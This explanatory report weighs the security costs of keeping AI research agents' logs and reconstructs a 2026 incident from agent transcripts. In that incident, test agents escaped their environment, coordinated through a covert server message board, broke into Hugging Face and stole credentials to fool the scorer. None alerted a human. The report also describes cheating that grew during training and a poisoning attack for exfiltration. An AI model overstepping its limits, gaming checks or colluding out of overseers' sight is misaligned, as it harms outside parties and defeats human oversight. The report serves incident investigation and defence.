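# Keeping or Deleting the Logs of AI Research Agents: The Security Tradeoff

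## The records AI research agents leave and who might steal them

An AI research agent is an AI model that plans, codes, runs and interprets experiments through software tools, with little human input. Companies that build AI now use such agents in their own research. Each run produces research records, which consist of a transcript (the ordered record of what the agent received, wrote and did), a code history and experiment logs. The company can use these records to debug a program, repeat an experiment, investigate an incident or train a later model. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service could steal them to learn how the company builds its systems, so the company has to choose how much to keep.

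Agents now do enough research work that the choice to keep or delete their logs matters a great deal. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents in the company's research organization were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every workday of human labor. Before June, they had done less work than the humans. The median researcher there used more than $600 of inference (the computation needed to run a model) a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. At Anthropic, Claude had written more than 80% of newly merged code by May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. When a company discovers that agents have compromised its research infrastructure, as OpenAI did around the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, it needs a record of what they did.

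### One run, from assignment to result

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes in unusual detail what a run leaves on disk. TasteVal is a benchmark, a set of test tasks, for how well AI models design experiments. One model, the Researcher, decides which experiments to run. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports back. In the sample task, the Researcher must pick 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The goal is for a small language model trained on the selection to predict clean text as well as possible.

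The first record is the prompt, which holds the assignment, the rules, the budget and the location of the data. The model then writes a chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it acts. People in the field call this text "raw" if nobody has summarized it. In the sample run, the Researcher next sends the Coder a description of a baseline experiment that gives each language an equal share, filters nothing and leaves every setting at its default.

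The Coder reads files, writes a selection program and launches the training script. Each action is a tool call, and its output comes back as more text. During training, the Coder sends metrics such as the loss, a measure of prediction error, to MLflow, a server for tracking experiments. The finished experiment leaves a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights, or learned parameters) and a report with loss curves, tables and a file of settings. It also leaves an audit folder with the code as run and notes on the Coder's reasoning and checks. The Researcher reads the report and designs the next experiment. Claude Opus 5.5, the best performer on the benchmark, proposed about 24 experiments per run on average.

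A company's agents also leave commits and notes to each other. A commit is a saved change to a shared codebase, recorded with its author, time and description. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents working in parallel on an open problem in AI safety shared findings with each other over 800 cumulative hours of work. Such notes are short, and because agents write them to pass on what worked, they may contain more useful information per word than any other record.

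Very little of this has to outlast the run. The prompt, the reasoning and the tool results have to stay in the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, only while the model is using them. Jaffe and Sherburn cap that window at 200,000 tokens. When it fills, the software condenses the history or drops the oldest messages, so a complete transcript exists only if someone has set up the software to save one to disk. The experiment can't run without its code and configuration files, but it doesn't need their earlier versions. The sample run has a loss curve because the Researcher asked for a reading every 50 training steps, and it has notes from the Coder because the Coder's instructions require them.

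Jaffe and Sherburn save each trained model's scores but discard its checkpoint. They also keep the audit folder, which is limited to 50 MB and must contain enough to rebuild the model.

After each run, an auditing model read all the transcripts and logs to check whether the agent had earned its scores by permitted means, and the two researchers confirmed every flag by hand. Every task forbids training on the validation set, the data reserved for checking progress, but a third of the invalid submissions came from doing so. Someone who saw only the final score would have thought the result was good.

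### Research judgment in the records

TasteVal is evidence that the records of AI research agents now hold more of value than code, because the agents do more than implement experiments that people designed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of eight tasks, and gave them the same Coder and the same budget as the models. The budget was 40 hours of computing on one H100, a high-end AI chip, within 120 hours of clock time. They took the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline, then compared how much computing the baseline and each model needed to reach the same score.

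Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results differ greatly from task to task. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of frontier models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust this trend more than any one model's figure.

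This is limited evidence about an archive. The researchers set the problem in advance, so the benchmark doesn't test the choice of what to work on. Its tasks also have quick, clean scores. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though the drop was not statistically significant on so few tasks. They also labeled 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature, and the human experts produced none either.

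An archive of agent records can be valuable even if it contains no inventions. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Agent records document that process in detail. In one TasteVal variant, which made the model keep thinking while experiments ran, it often predicted numerical results in advance and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. Someone reading those transcripts learns the reasons for an experiment as well as its outcome.

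Anthropic has shown that someone can find such decisions in stored transcripts of ordinary research work, with enough context for a model to weigh them. Its staff took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were working with Claude, and found 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour. They showed various models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the human or the AI had the better suggestion. The judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. These figures do not show that the model has better judgment than researchers in general, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the human went wrong.

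Records of decisions may be enough to teach judgment. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained language models further on journals' publication decisions. The models learned to rate research pitches that eleven frontier models ranked barely better than chance. The pitches were in management research, so it is only a plausible guess that the same would work for AI experiments. Decisions are also a small part of the records for now, since OpenAI finds that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write.

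### What counts as an algorithmic insight

The know-how at stake is usually called algorithmic insight. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, define it in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar qualities. The definition covers methods for training a model, such as architectures and ways of cleaning data at scale, methods for improving it after training, and methods for running it faster or better. It excludes model weights, raw datasets, computing power and general knowledge that is already public.

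In the sample task, the web text is data and the trained model is weights, so neither counts. A rule for choosing documents would count if it beat every published method. That rule would appear in the experiment description, the code, the Coder's notes and probably the chain of thought, so deleting any one of these would leave the others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same point about training recipes, which exist at once as code, as documents and in people's heads. They also warn that leftover checkpoints, experimental branches and abandoned code repositories can all contain sensitive work under weaker protection than the main copy.

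Such insights matter because they reduce the need for hardware. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. To benefit from a stolen method, a thief still needs chips, data and engineers, or a buyer who has them.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into classes by operational capacity (OC), from lone amateurs to the largest state operations. Each class has a rough limit on the people, time and money available for a single operation.

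| Class | People and time | Budget up to | Who this covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Many individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Many leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
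| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND puts insiders in the third row because defending against them takes a comparable investment, but they fit it awkwardly. A disgruntled researcher has nowhere near $1 million or ten colleagues to help, but may already have permission to open the archive. RAND also pairs each class with an insight security level, ISL1 to ISL5, describing the protection that would probably stop it.

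The classes come from RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights. To apply them to insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten asynchronously. They also held eight interviews and searched the literature. The experts judged which attacks each class could carry out and how well defenses would hold, and the researchers looked for gaps between the two.

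The result is structured expert opinion, not an estimate of how often thefts happen. Four panelists had a background in security engineering and four in security leadership, while one had expertise in AI research. The panel also met before agents took over much of the work, so applying its ratings to an archive of agent transcripts takes some extrapolation. The experts thought several routes were feasible even for the weakest attackers, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, and this finding probably carries over well. For example, someone with a $1,000 budget could steal transcripts from a store with the wrong access setting.

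### Three decisions, and the cost of storage

Retention means keeping records for some period, and a retention limit is the age at which their owner must delete them. Minimization means recording less, keeping it for less time or keeping fewer copies. Both terms involve three decisions that are easy to confuse: what to record, how long to keep it, and who can read it.

Jaffe and Sherburn recorded nearly everything except the trained models, but limited who could read what. The Researcher could open the reports but not the Coder's code. An assistant model that answered questions about progress saw only a recent part of the Coder's transcript and was told not to reveal code or passwords. Only the auditor could read everything. A developer worried about theft could copy this arrangement without deleting any files.

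The three decisions also differ in how reversible they are. An owner can widen access later if an investigation calls for it, but it cannot recover a chain of thought that was never saved or a transcript that it has securely deleted. Tightening access after a theft does nothing about the copy the thief already has.

A hypothetical laboratory might run 1,000 AI research agents, each writing 5 million tokens a day at about 4 bytes a token. Each agent would produce 20 MB of text a day, and the whole laboratory would produce 20 GB a day, or 7.3 TB a year, excluding checkpoints.

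Storing a full year of this text costs about $146 a month, assuming a price of two cents per gigabyte per month. That is roughly half the average cost of one Opus 5.5 run on TasteVal. A laboratory with a hundred times as much text would pay $14,600 a month, which the median OpenAI researcher spends on inference in less than 25 days. Backups and search indexes would multiply the bill a few times, but storage would still cost little compared with inference.

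Checkpoints take up far more space than text. The small language model in the sample task has 33.5 million parameters, which fill 134 MB when saved at 4 bytes each. One of the invented agents takes nearly a week to write that much text, and frontier models are thousands of times larger. A developer may well delete checkpoints to save money, but storage cost alone will rarely determine whether it keeps text. Text's small size also makes it easier to steal. Over a 100-megabit connection, a thief could copy a day of the laboratory's text in under half an hour and the full year's in about a week.

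## What a stolen archive of agent records gives away

A thief who copies a company's current code learns which methods the company uses. An archive of agent records also reveals failed experiments, the reasons for each choice, the settings agents tried, unreleased results and sometimes passwords. Much of this would be slow and expensive to work out from the code alone.

### What the final code leaves out

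Records of failed experiments are probably the most valuable thing a thief would get from the archive beyond the final code. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes progress in AI software as trying ideas and seeing which ones work. Researchers or agents come up with the ideas, and testing them takes computing power. The final code contains only the ideas that passed, so a competitor who doesn't know which ones failed will have to pay for many of the same tests.

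All this testing can cost far more than the final training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using $5.6 million of computing for the final run of its V3 model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this excluded earlier research and trial experiments, and that analysts put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The hardware figure overstates the cost of developing V3, since the same hardware can serve other projects for years, but the final run was probably still a small part of the cost of learning how to train the model.

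Tadepalli uses an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to relate the two inputs, with L for research labor (human or AI) and C for the computing power available for research:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

If a stolen archive let a competitor skip half the experiments it would otherwise run, the effect would be like doubling its computing power, C, which multiplies progress by 2^0.45, an increase of about 37%. If the archive also halved the labor needed, progress would double. A thief with as much labor as the victim but a tenth of the computing power would progress at about 35% of the victim's rate, and would have to skip nine in ten experiments to match it. Nobody has measured how many experiments a real archive would save. The number may be modest, because an idea that fails at one company because of a bug, or at one model size, can still work elsewhere.

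The archive also contains experiment logs, which record the values that agents tried for each setting and the loss each one produced, while the code contains only one value per setting. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far a model's weights move at each training step. The logged results show which settings matter and how the best values change as models grow, which helps someone with different chips or a smaller model.

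Choices about data may matter more than choices about model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They estimate that better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Training each model took at most 10^19 operations, roughly a ten-millionth of what a frontier model takes, so the ratio may differ at full scale. If it holds, a thief who takes only the model code misses the larger part of the gain. The code for filtering text would provide some of what is missing, but the reasons for keeping one source and dropping another are more likely to be in transcripts like the one from TasteVal's sample task, where an agent had to select training text.

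Companies keep some results secret because they show how far the company has come. One example is pretraining loss, a model's prediction error before the later stages of training. When Anthropic published its loss curve in December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that labs rarely share this kind of data. Experiment logs routinely contain loss curves, including those of models a company is still testing.

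Archives can also contain credentials, meaning passwords and the keys that programs use to identify themselves to each other. If an agent prints a configuration file while looking for a bug, any password in the file ends up in the transcript, and a thief can use it to enter other systems. The owner can repair this loss by canceling the password, but can't undo the leak of a training method.

### Why bulk is no protection

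Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: size, access, medium and observability. They add two that affect its value to a thief, transferability and shelf life (how long the insight stays useful and exclusive). The table applies all of these except shelf life to an archive of agent records.

| Property | Why it matters | Effect of keeping an archive |
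|---|---|---|
| Size | A thief can memorize or copy a simple idea more easily than a complex system | Agents often state an idea in a few sentences before they write the code |
| Access | Each person who works with an insight is another possible leak | Anyone who can search the archive can read about other teams' projects |
| Medium | The form of an insight determines which attacks can reach it | Judgments that a human researcher might never write down become text files |
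| Observability | Outsiders can infer some insights from a product's behavior | The records also describe methods that leave no trace in the product |
| Transferability | A method that works on many models and chips is worth more | Notes on failed variants help a thief adapt the method to another system |

The size of an archive may not protect it from a thief, because its most valuable part may be one paragraph among terabytes of text. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Workshop participants said an insight this compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

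Finding that paragraph is affordable. The hypothetical laboratory's agents write about 1.8 trillion tokens a year. If a cheap model can read a million tokens for 10 cents, reading them all would cost about $180,000. That is too much for a lone professional hacker (OC2) but well within the budget of a major criminal group (OC3). A thief could instead start with a keyword search, or with the notes that agents write to each other, and read 1% of the text for about $1,800.

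A thief who takes only selected records is also harder to catch. Copying the full year of records takes a week, which gives the owner's network monitors a good chance of detecting the theft, but copying 1% takes less than two hours.

A competitor can guess at a released model's design by studying its speed and answers, but that won't uncover a subtle training trick. When a method leaves no trace in the product, a competitor may be able to learn it only from the agent records, the staff or the code.

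### Turning stolen records into a better model

A thief can run stolen weights at once but has to build something with a stolen insight, though the insight can be used again in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Anyone who had stolen the technique before its publication would have gained no model, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

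A thief still needs chips, data and engineers to do this, but appears to need less hardware than outsiders had believed. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) adds that outside estimates of training compute had been much too high. Stolen methods are more useful to a thief when they account for more of a model's strength.

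Some observers concluded that computing power is becoming a weak barrier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations, and guessed that training a model in the Claude Opus 4 series took about 25,000 H100 chips. These are informal estimates, but few organizations other than large companies and governments have that many chips, so hardware is still a serious obstacle to training a frontier model from scratch.

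Thieves with fewer resources could look for the methods that developers apply after the main training, such as fine-tuning and prompting techniques. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single these out because small teams can use them cheaply to improve public models. Kaplan's figures, reported by Faisal, give some idea of how much the later stages can add. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Kaplan attributes the increase to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. At large scale this also takes a lot of computing, so a small team could copy only part of the gain.

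A victim would struggle to undo any of this. Intellectual property specialists Justin Pierce and Brandon Phemester discuss *Waymo v. Uber*, a dispute over designs for self-driving cars, in Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026). The court focused on whether Waymo's information had already entered Uber's engineering work, where it could influence decisions in ways that nobody could reliably isolate or reverse. It treated this as irreparable harm. The use of stolen records of failed experiments would be even harder to trace, because avoiding a dead end leaves no evidence in a competitor's product.

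### Routes into the logs

DeepSeek also provides the clearest public example of exposed AI logs. On January 29, 2025, the cloud-security firm Wiz reported that it had found a DeepSeek database open to the internet with no password. Wiz's researchers found it within minutes of starting to look, according to Fortune (2025). The database contained chat histories, internal operating details and API secrets (keys that let one program use another). Visitors had full control over it, so they could have altered the records as well as read them. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Communications of the ACM that the database included more than a million lines of log streams.

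DeepSeek's exposed logs went back to January 6, according to BeyondMachines' *Researchers discover DeepSeek servers exposed unprotected leaking sensitive records*. Wiz announced its discovery 23 days later, so a rule to delete logs after 30 days would have removed none of them, but a password would have protected them all. The logs came mainly from a service for customers rather than from research agents, and Wiz's discovery doesn't establish whether anyone else had copied them.

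As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a theft of an archive of AI research agents' records, but this is only weak evidence that such archives are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice, and a company that does notice may prefer not to announce it. Without a reported case, concern about theft rests on related incidents and on expert judgment about which routes attackers could use.

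DeepSeek's database combined two of the routes that RAND's experts considered feasible for even the weakest attackers. Outsiders could get in through misconfigured storage, and the credentials exposed inside could have given them further access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that real attacks usually chain several techniques. A research archive would be open to the same sequence if, for instance, an engineer set up a temporary log store to investigate a bug and forgot to restrict access to it.

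Extra copies are another weak point, because an owner may guard the main archive well but forget the backup, the search index or the tracking server. Many agent systems also keep memories and summaries across sessions, as Pierce and Phemester point out, so one disclosure of a secret can become many. Agents can also create copies that nobody planned. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation. It reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the cache of a server meant for installing software. A cleanup that covered only the official transcript store would have missed them.

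If a laboratory sends its agents' logs to an outside monitoring service, that service holds a second archive under its own access rules. An attacker who breaks into one vendor may get the records of several laboratories. Attackers may also compromise the software that handles the logs. The RAND panel rated attacks through the software supply chain, such as tampering with an open-source component, as highly feasible for every class of attacker. It thought weaker attackers would find it much harder to compromise hardware.

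The experts worried most about leaks through employees. Attackers can bribe or blackmail them or get their own candidate hired, and honest employees sometimes reveal too much at a conference. Employees can normally give away only what they know or can reach, but a searchable archive gives them access to projects they never worked on. Stealing research also takes less skill, because someone who doesn't understand an experiment can still copy the transcript in which an agent explains it.

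Internal AI tools can leak records without any theft. Suppose an employee asks a company assistant why a restricted project changed its training method, and the answer is in a transcript the employee has no permission to open. The assistant has a credential for the whole archive because it has to serve everyone. The storage system checks that credential and returns the transcript, which the assistant then summarizes for the employee.

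Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on controlling what agents may do. It argues that a system should check every tool call against the authority a person delegated, instead of trusting a broad credential issued at the start. These checks can still miss an agent combining several harmless facts into a sensitive one, and the paper lists limits on such aggregation among the main unsolved problems.

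Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a more deliberate version of this attack, in which an adversary could plant text in a model's training data so that the finished model collects insights and sends them out when it encounters a trigger. Security staff at frontier AI companies told them that both this attack and accidental leaks by internal tools are growing concerns.

### How companies guard their own records

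OpenAI treats even short passages of raw reasoning as secret. METR's private report to the company on the Hugging Face incident contained more than 100 snippets of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some figures about the transcripts and part of one agent's name. It was much stricter about publication than about supervised reading, as it had shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts with the investigators.

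The limit is good evidence of what OpenAI considers sensitive, but weaker evidence of how much a competitor would learn, because a company may cite intellectual property out of general caution.

Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that the company said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. The redactions weren't confined to agent records, but the same concern applies to a stolen archive of them.

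Records can also endanger people outside the company. While testing unreleased models in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, they said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. But they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they are moving their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027.

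The companies are withholding their methods and the exact timelines of discovery. Full transcripts of this work would presumably contain the methods, and their timestamps would reveal the timelines. The timelines may be sensitive too, because an attacker who knew how long the models took could estimate how hard the weaknesses are to find. Anthropic and OpenAI announced tighter access and did not mention deleting anything, which makes sense if defenders still need the details.

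Secrecy of this kind may only delay others. The two companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Other developers may also find training methods for themselves.

### The argument that deletion protects little

A skeptic could say that deleting old records achieves little, because the current code contains the best methods and the staff know them. An attacker who can reach the archive can probably reach the code too. Staff could also reveal the methods through bribery or careless talk, however few logs a company keeps.

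Deleting transcripts does little to protect methods in current use, because many engineers can still open the code. There is also little point in hiding a method that competitors have since discovered.

The argument is much weaker for work that never reached the code. A human researcher who spends a month on a failed idea remembers it and can tell a new employer about it. An agent's model retains nothing from a run after its context is gone, unless someone saves the records or trains on them, and often nobody will have read the whole transcript. Where agents do more work than people, as at OpenAI, staff can hardly follow all of it closely. The records may therefore be the only detailed account of many failed experiments. Deleting them would keep that account from a thief, but the company would also lose it and might have to pay for the same experiment twice.

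An archive also brings together information that individual employees know only in part. The central principle of insight security, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, is compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that few people or systems hold all of it. An archive that many people can search undoes that division, even if every item in it also exists elsewhere. Deletion would help, but dividing the archive by project would also help, without destroying any records.

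Deletion also protects less the longer a thief has access. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory has kept a year of text and a thief copies everything in a single visit. A 30-day retention limit would reduce the theft from 365 days of text to 30, or by 92%. If the thief then stayed undetected for another 180 days and copied each day's output, the limit would reduce the theft from 545 days of text to 210, or by only 61%. Recent records are likely to be worth more than old ones, so the reduction in value would be smaller than these reductions in volume.

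## Reconstructing incidents from agent transcripts

A retention limit reduces the records available to investigators as well as to thieves. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 gives some idea of how much investigators need. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into another company, and OpenAI and a team of outside researchers later reconstructed the attack from the agents' records. The agents were taking a hacking test rather than doing research, but they ran on OpenAI's research infrastructure and left the same kinds of records as research agents.

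### The attack and its earliest traces

In the test, ExploitGym, a model gets a program with a known flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some tasks were probably impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They used a shared server meant for installing software to find each other and reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and copied credentials, private data and source code.

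In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces related behavior back to May 8. An agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files it couldn't open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the software server, and accidentally left a file there. On May 12 another agent left a note on the server asking others for a missing file, and by May 26 agents were getting onto the internet this way.

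On July 20, OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion. The record from May 8 was then 73 days old. The company's list of key events also includes a file that agents wrote to the server on April 20. The table shows how old each trace was on July 20 and which of three retention limits would have preserved it until then.

| Date | Event | Age on July 20 | Shortest sufficient limit (30, 60 or 90 days) |
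|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | First known file that agents wrote to the server | 91 days | None |
| May 8 | Failed attempt to reach the internet through the server | 73 days | 90 days |
| May 12 | First note from one agent to others | 69 days | 90 days |
| May 26 | First internet access through the server | 55 days | 60 days |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator rights on the server | 24 days | 30 days |
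| July 11 | Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's systems | 9 days | 30 days |

With a 30-day limit, OpenAI would still have had records of the attack. It would have lost those from the weeks when agents first learned to use the server and the model behind most of the attack was in training.

The records were still needed after July 20. The outside researchers made their last visit on August 15 and 16, when the newest transcripts from the attack were more than a month old. If a 30-day limit had stayed in force during the investigation, all of them would have been deleted before that visit.

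OpenAI used ordinary security records to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its agents, but could not determine the reason for the attack from them. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity on the software server. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and it had seen the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

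There had been earlier warnings. Around May 26, an internal team noticed agents passing messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, responders followed up another alert and found agents using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company is judging its own system in hindsight, but the claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. The records were informative in June too, but nobody drew the right conclusion from them.

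Old records also helped the agents. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator rights. OpenAI had handled a compromise in early July more safely. It took the affected server offline, preserved its storage and started a new server with an empty cache. That put the old messages out of the agents' reach without destroying the evidence.

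### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

The outside team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16, and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

METR describes two main sources. One was a copy of the agents' main message board, with 1.2 million entries. Entries had a length limit, so agents had split their files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The reassembled entries made up the more than 70,000 messages and files already mentioned. The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, each covering one agent's run.

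Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents searched the full set for twelve kinds of behavior, such as attempts to deceive or alert people. OpenAI raised the team's usage limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The team estimates that it used about $400,000 in credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

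If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, storing them all would cost about 50 cents a month at the price assumed earlier. A company that keeps transcripts for accountability should therefore budget for reading them.

The team began with far less material. On the first visit it received about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, the team drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those to a transcript in the set. OpenAI repeated this with a larger sample and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

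OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which it had shared before. This time it had selected them with a simple search for agents that had interacted with the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. They linked six more to an agent in the set or to a script that such an agent had written, and couldn't trace the last one.

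The larger set changed the findings. After the second visit, the investigators were still unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was and did not yet know that agents had falsified some entries. The first selection had come from a search for steps OpenAI already knew about, so it was poor evidence about anything else. A developer that keeps only the transcripts its monitors have flagged would have the same problem in every investigation.

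### Sequence, motive and collaboration

METR could reconstruct the sequence in detail. Late on July 8, one agent posted the first message on what became the main board, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. The next morning an agent with the same task and a larger budget took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work to others. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials. By the afternoon of July 11 most agents on the board had joined the attack. In all, about 700 agents took part.

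METR's timing agrees closely with OpenAI's. METR puts the discovery of the credentials at about 9:40 on July 10 and the first commands on Hugging Face's systems at about 16:00 the next day, while OpenAI gives 9:41 and 16:07. The two accounts are not fully independent, because METR took some technical details from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines. They differ in places. For example, METR mentions two working credentials in that first discovery, while OpenAI counts 14.

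Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects something outside the agents ended their runs. A transcript records what an agent received and did, so it may contain nothing about a process that shuts the agent down. To explain such an event, an investigator also needs logs from the system that runs the agents.

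The raw reasoning was most useful for explaining the agents' motive. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the expected answer to any task. But according to METR, their chains of thought show that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the answer improperly. OpenAI instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test.

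OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. A log of actions alone would hardly have revealed this mistake. The mistake also affects how to prevent a repeat, since locking up the solutions does little to stop agents that can already generate them.

The evidence on motive is less clear than this account suggests. METR had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and found the two motives hard to separate. Their explanation fits the records better than simple theft of answers, but some agents may well have wanted answers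 too.

The transcripts contain clearer evidence that many of the agents recognized they were exceeding their instructions. These agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

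To study collaboration, the investigators had to combine the board with the transcripts. The board showed what agents posted under names they chose, and METR was at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent. Once the investigators had nearly all the transcripts, they could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They estimate that one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly selected agents had received work that originated with that coordinator.

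Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One common experiment was to crash the program the agent was supposed to attack, which would almost certainly make the agent fail. Such a run would look like an ordinary failure in a table of test results.

### Rereading old training runs

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed chains of thought, actions and final outputs from earlier training and test runs. It used AI to look for misconduct in millions of runs, including those that had produced the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI was asking questions that nobody had thought to ask when the runs took place.

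OpenAI found that cheating increased during training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied the library and received a reward, which made similar behavior more likely. Attempts to probe computer systems beyond the task also became more common during one training run.

The overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should have kept to themselves, rose sharply. The overall rate alone would not have revealed this increase, which OpenAI could measure because it still had the text of the messages.

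OpenAI also compared results across many attempts and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This is good evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the incident, and OpenAI needed only old scores and the board's messages to find it.

METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behavior arose in training, so the training trends come from OpenAI's own analysis. A developer could detect a trend in fairly common behavior by keeping a random sample of transcripts from each stage of training instead of every transcript. If 1% of runs contain some behavior, a sample of 10,000 will include about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth of its true value. Such a sample would be little use for studying very rare behavior or finding out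 what one particular agent did.

### Missing times and unreliable readers

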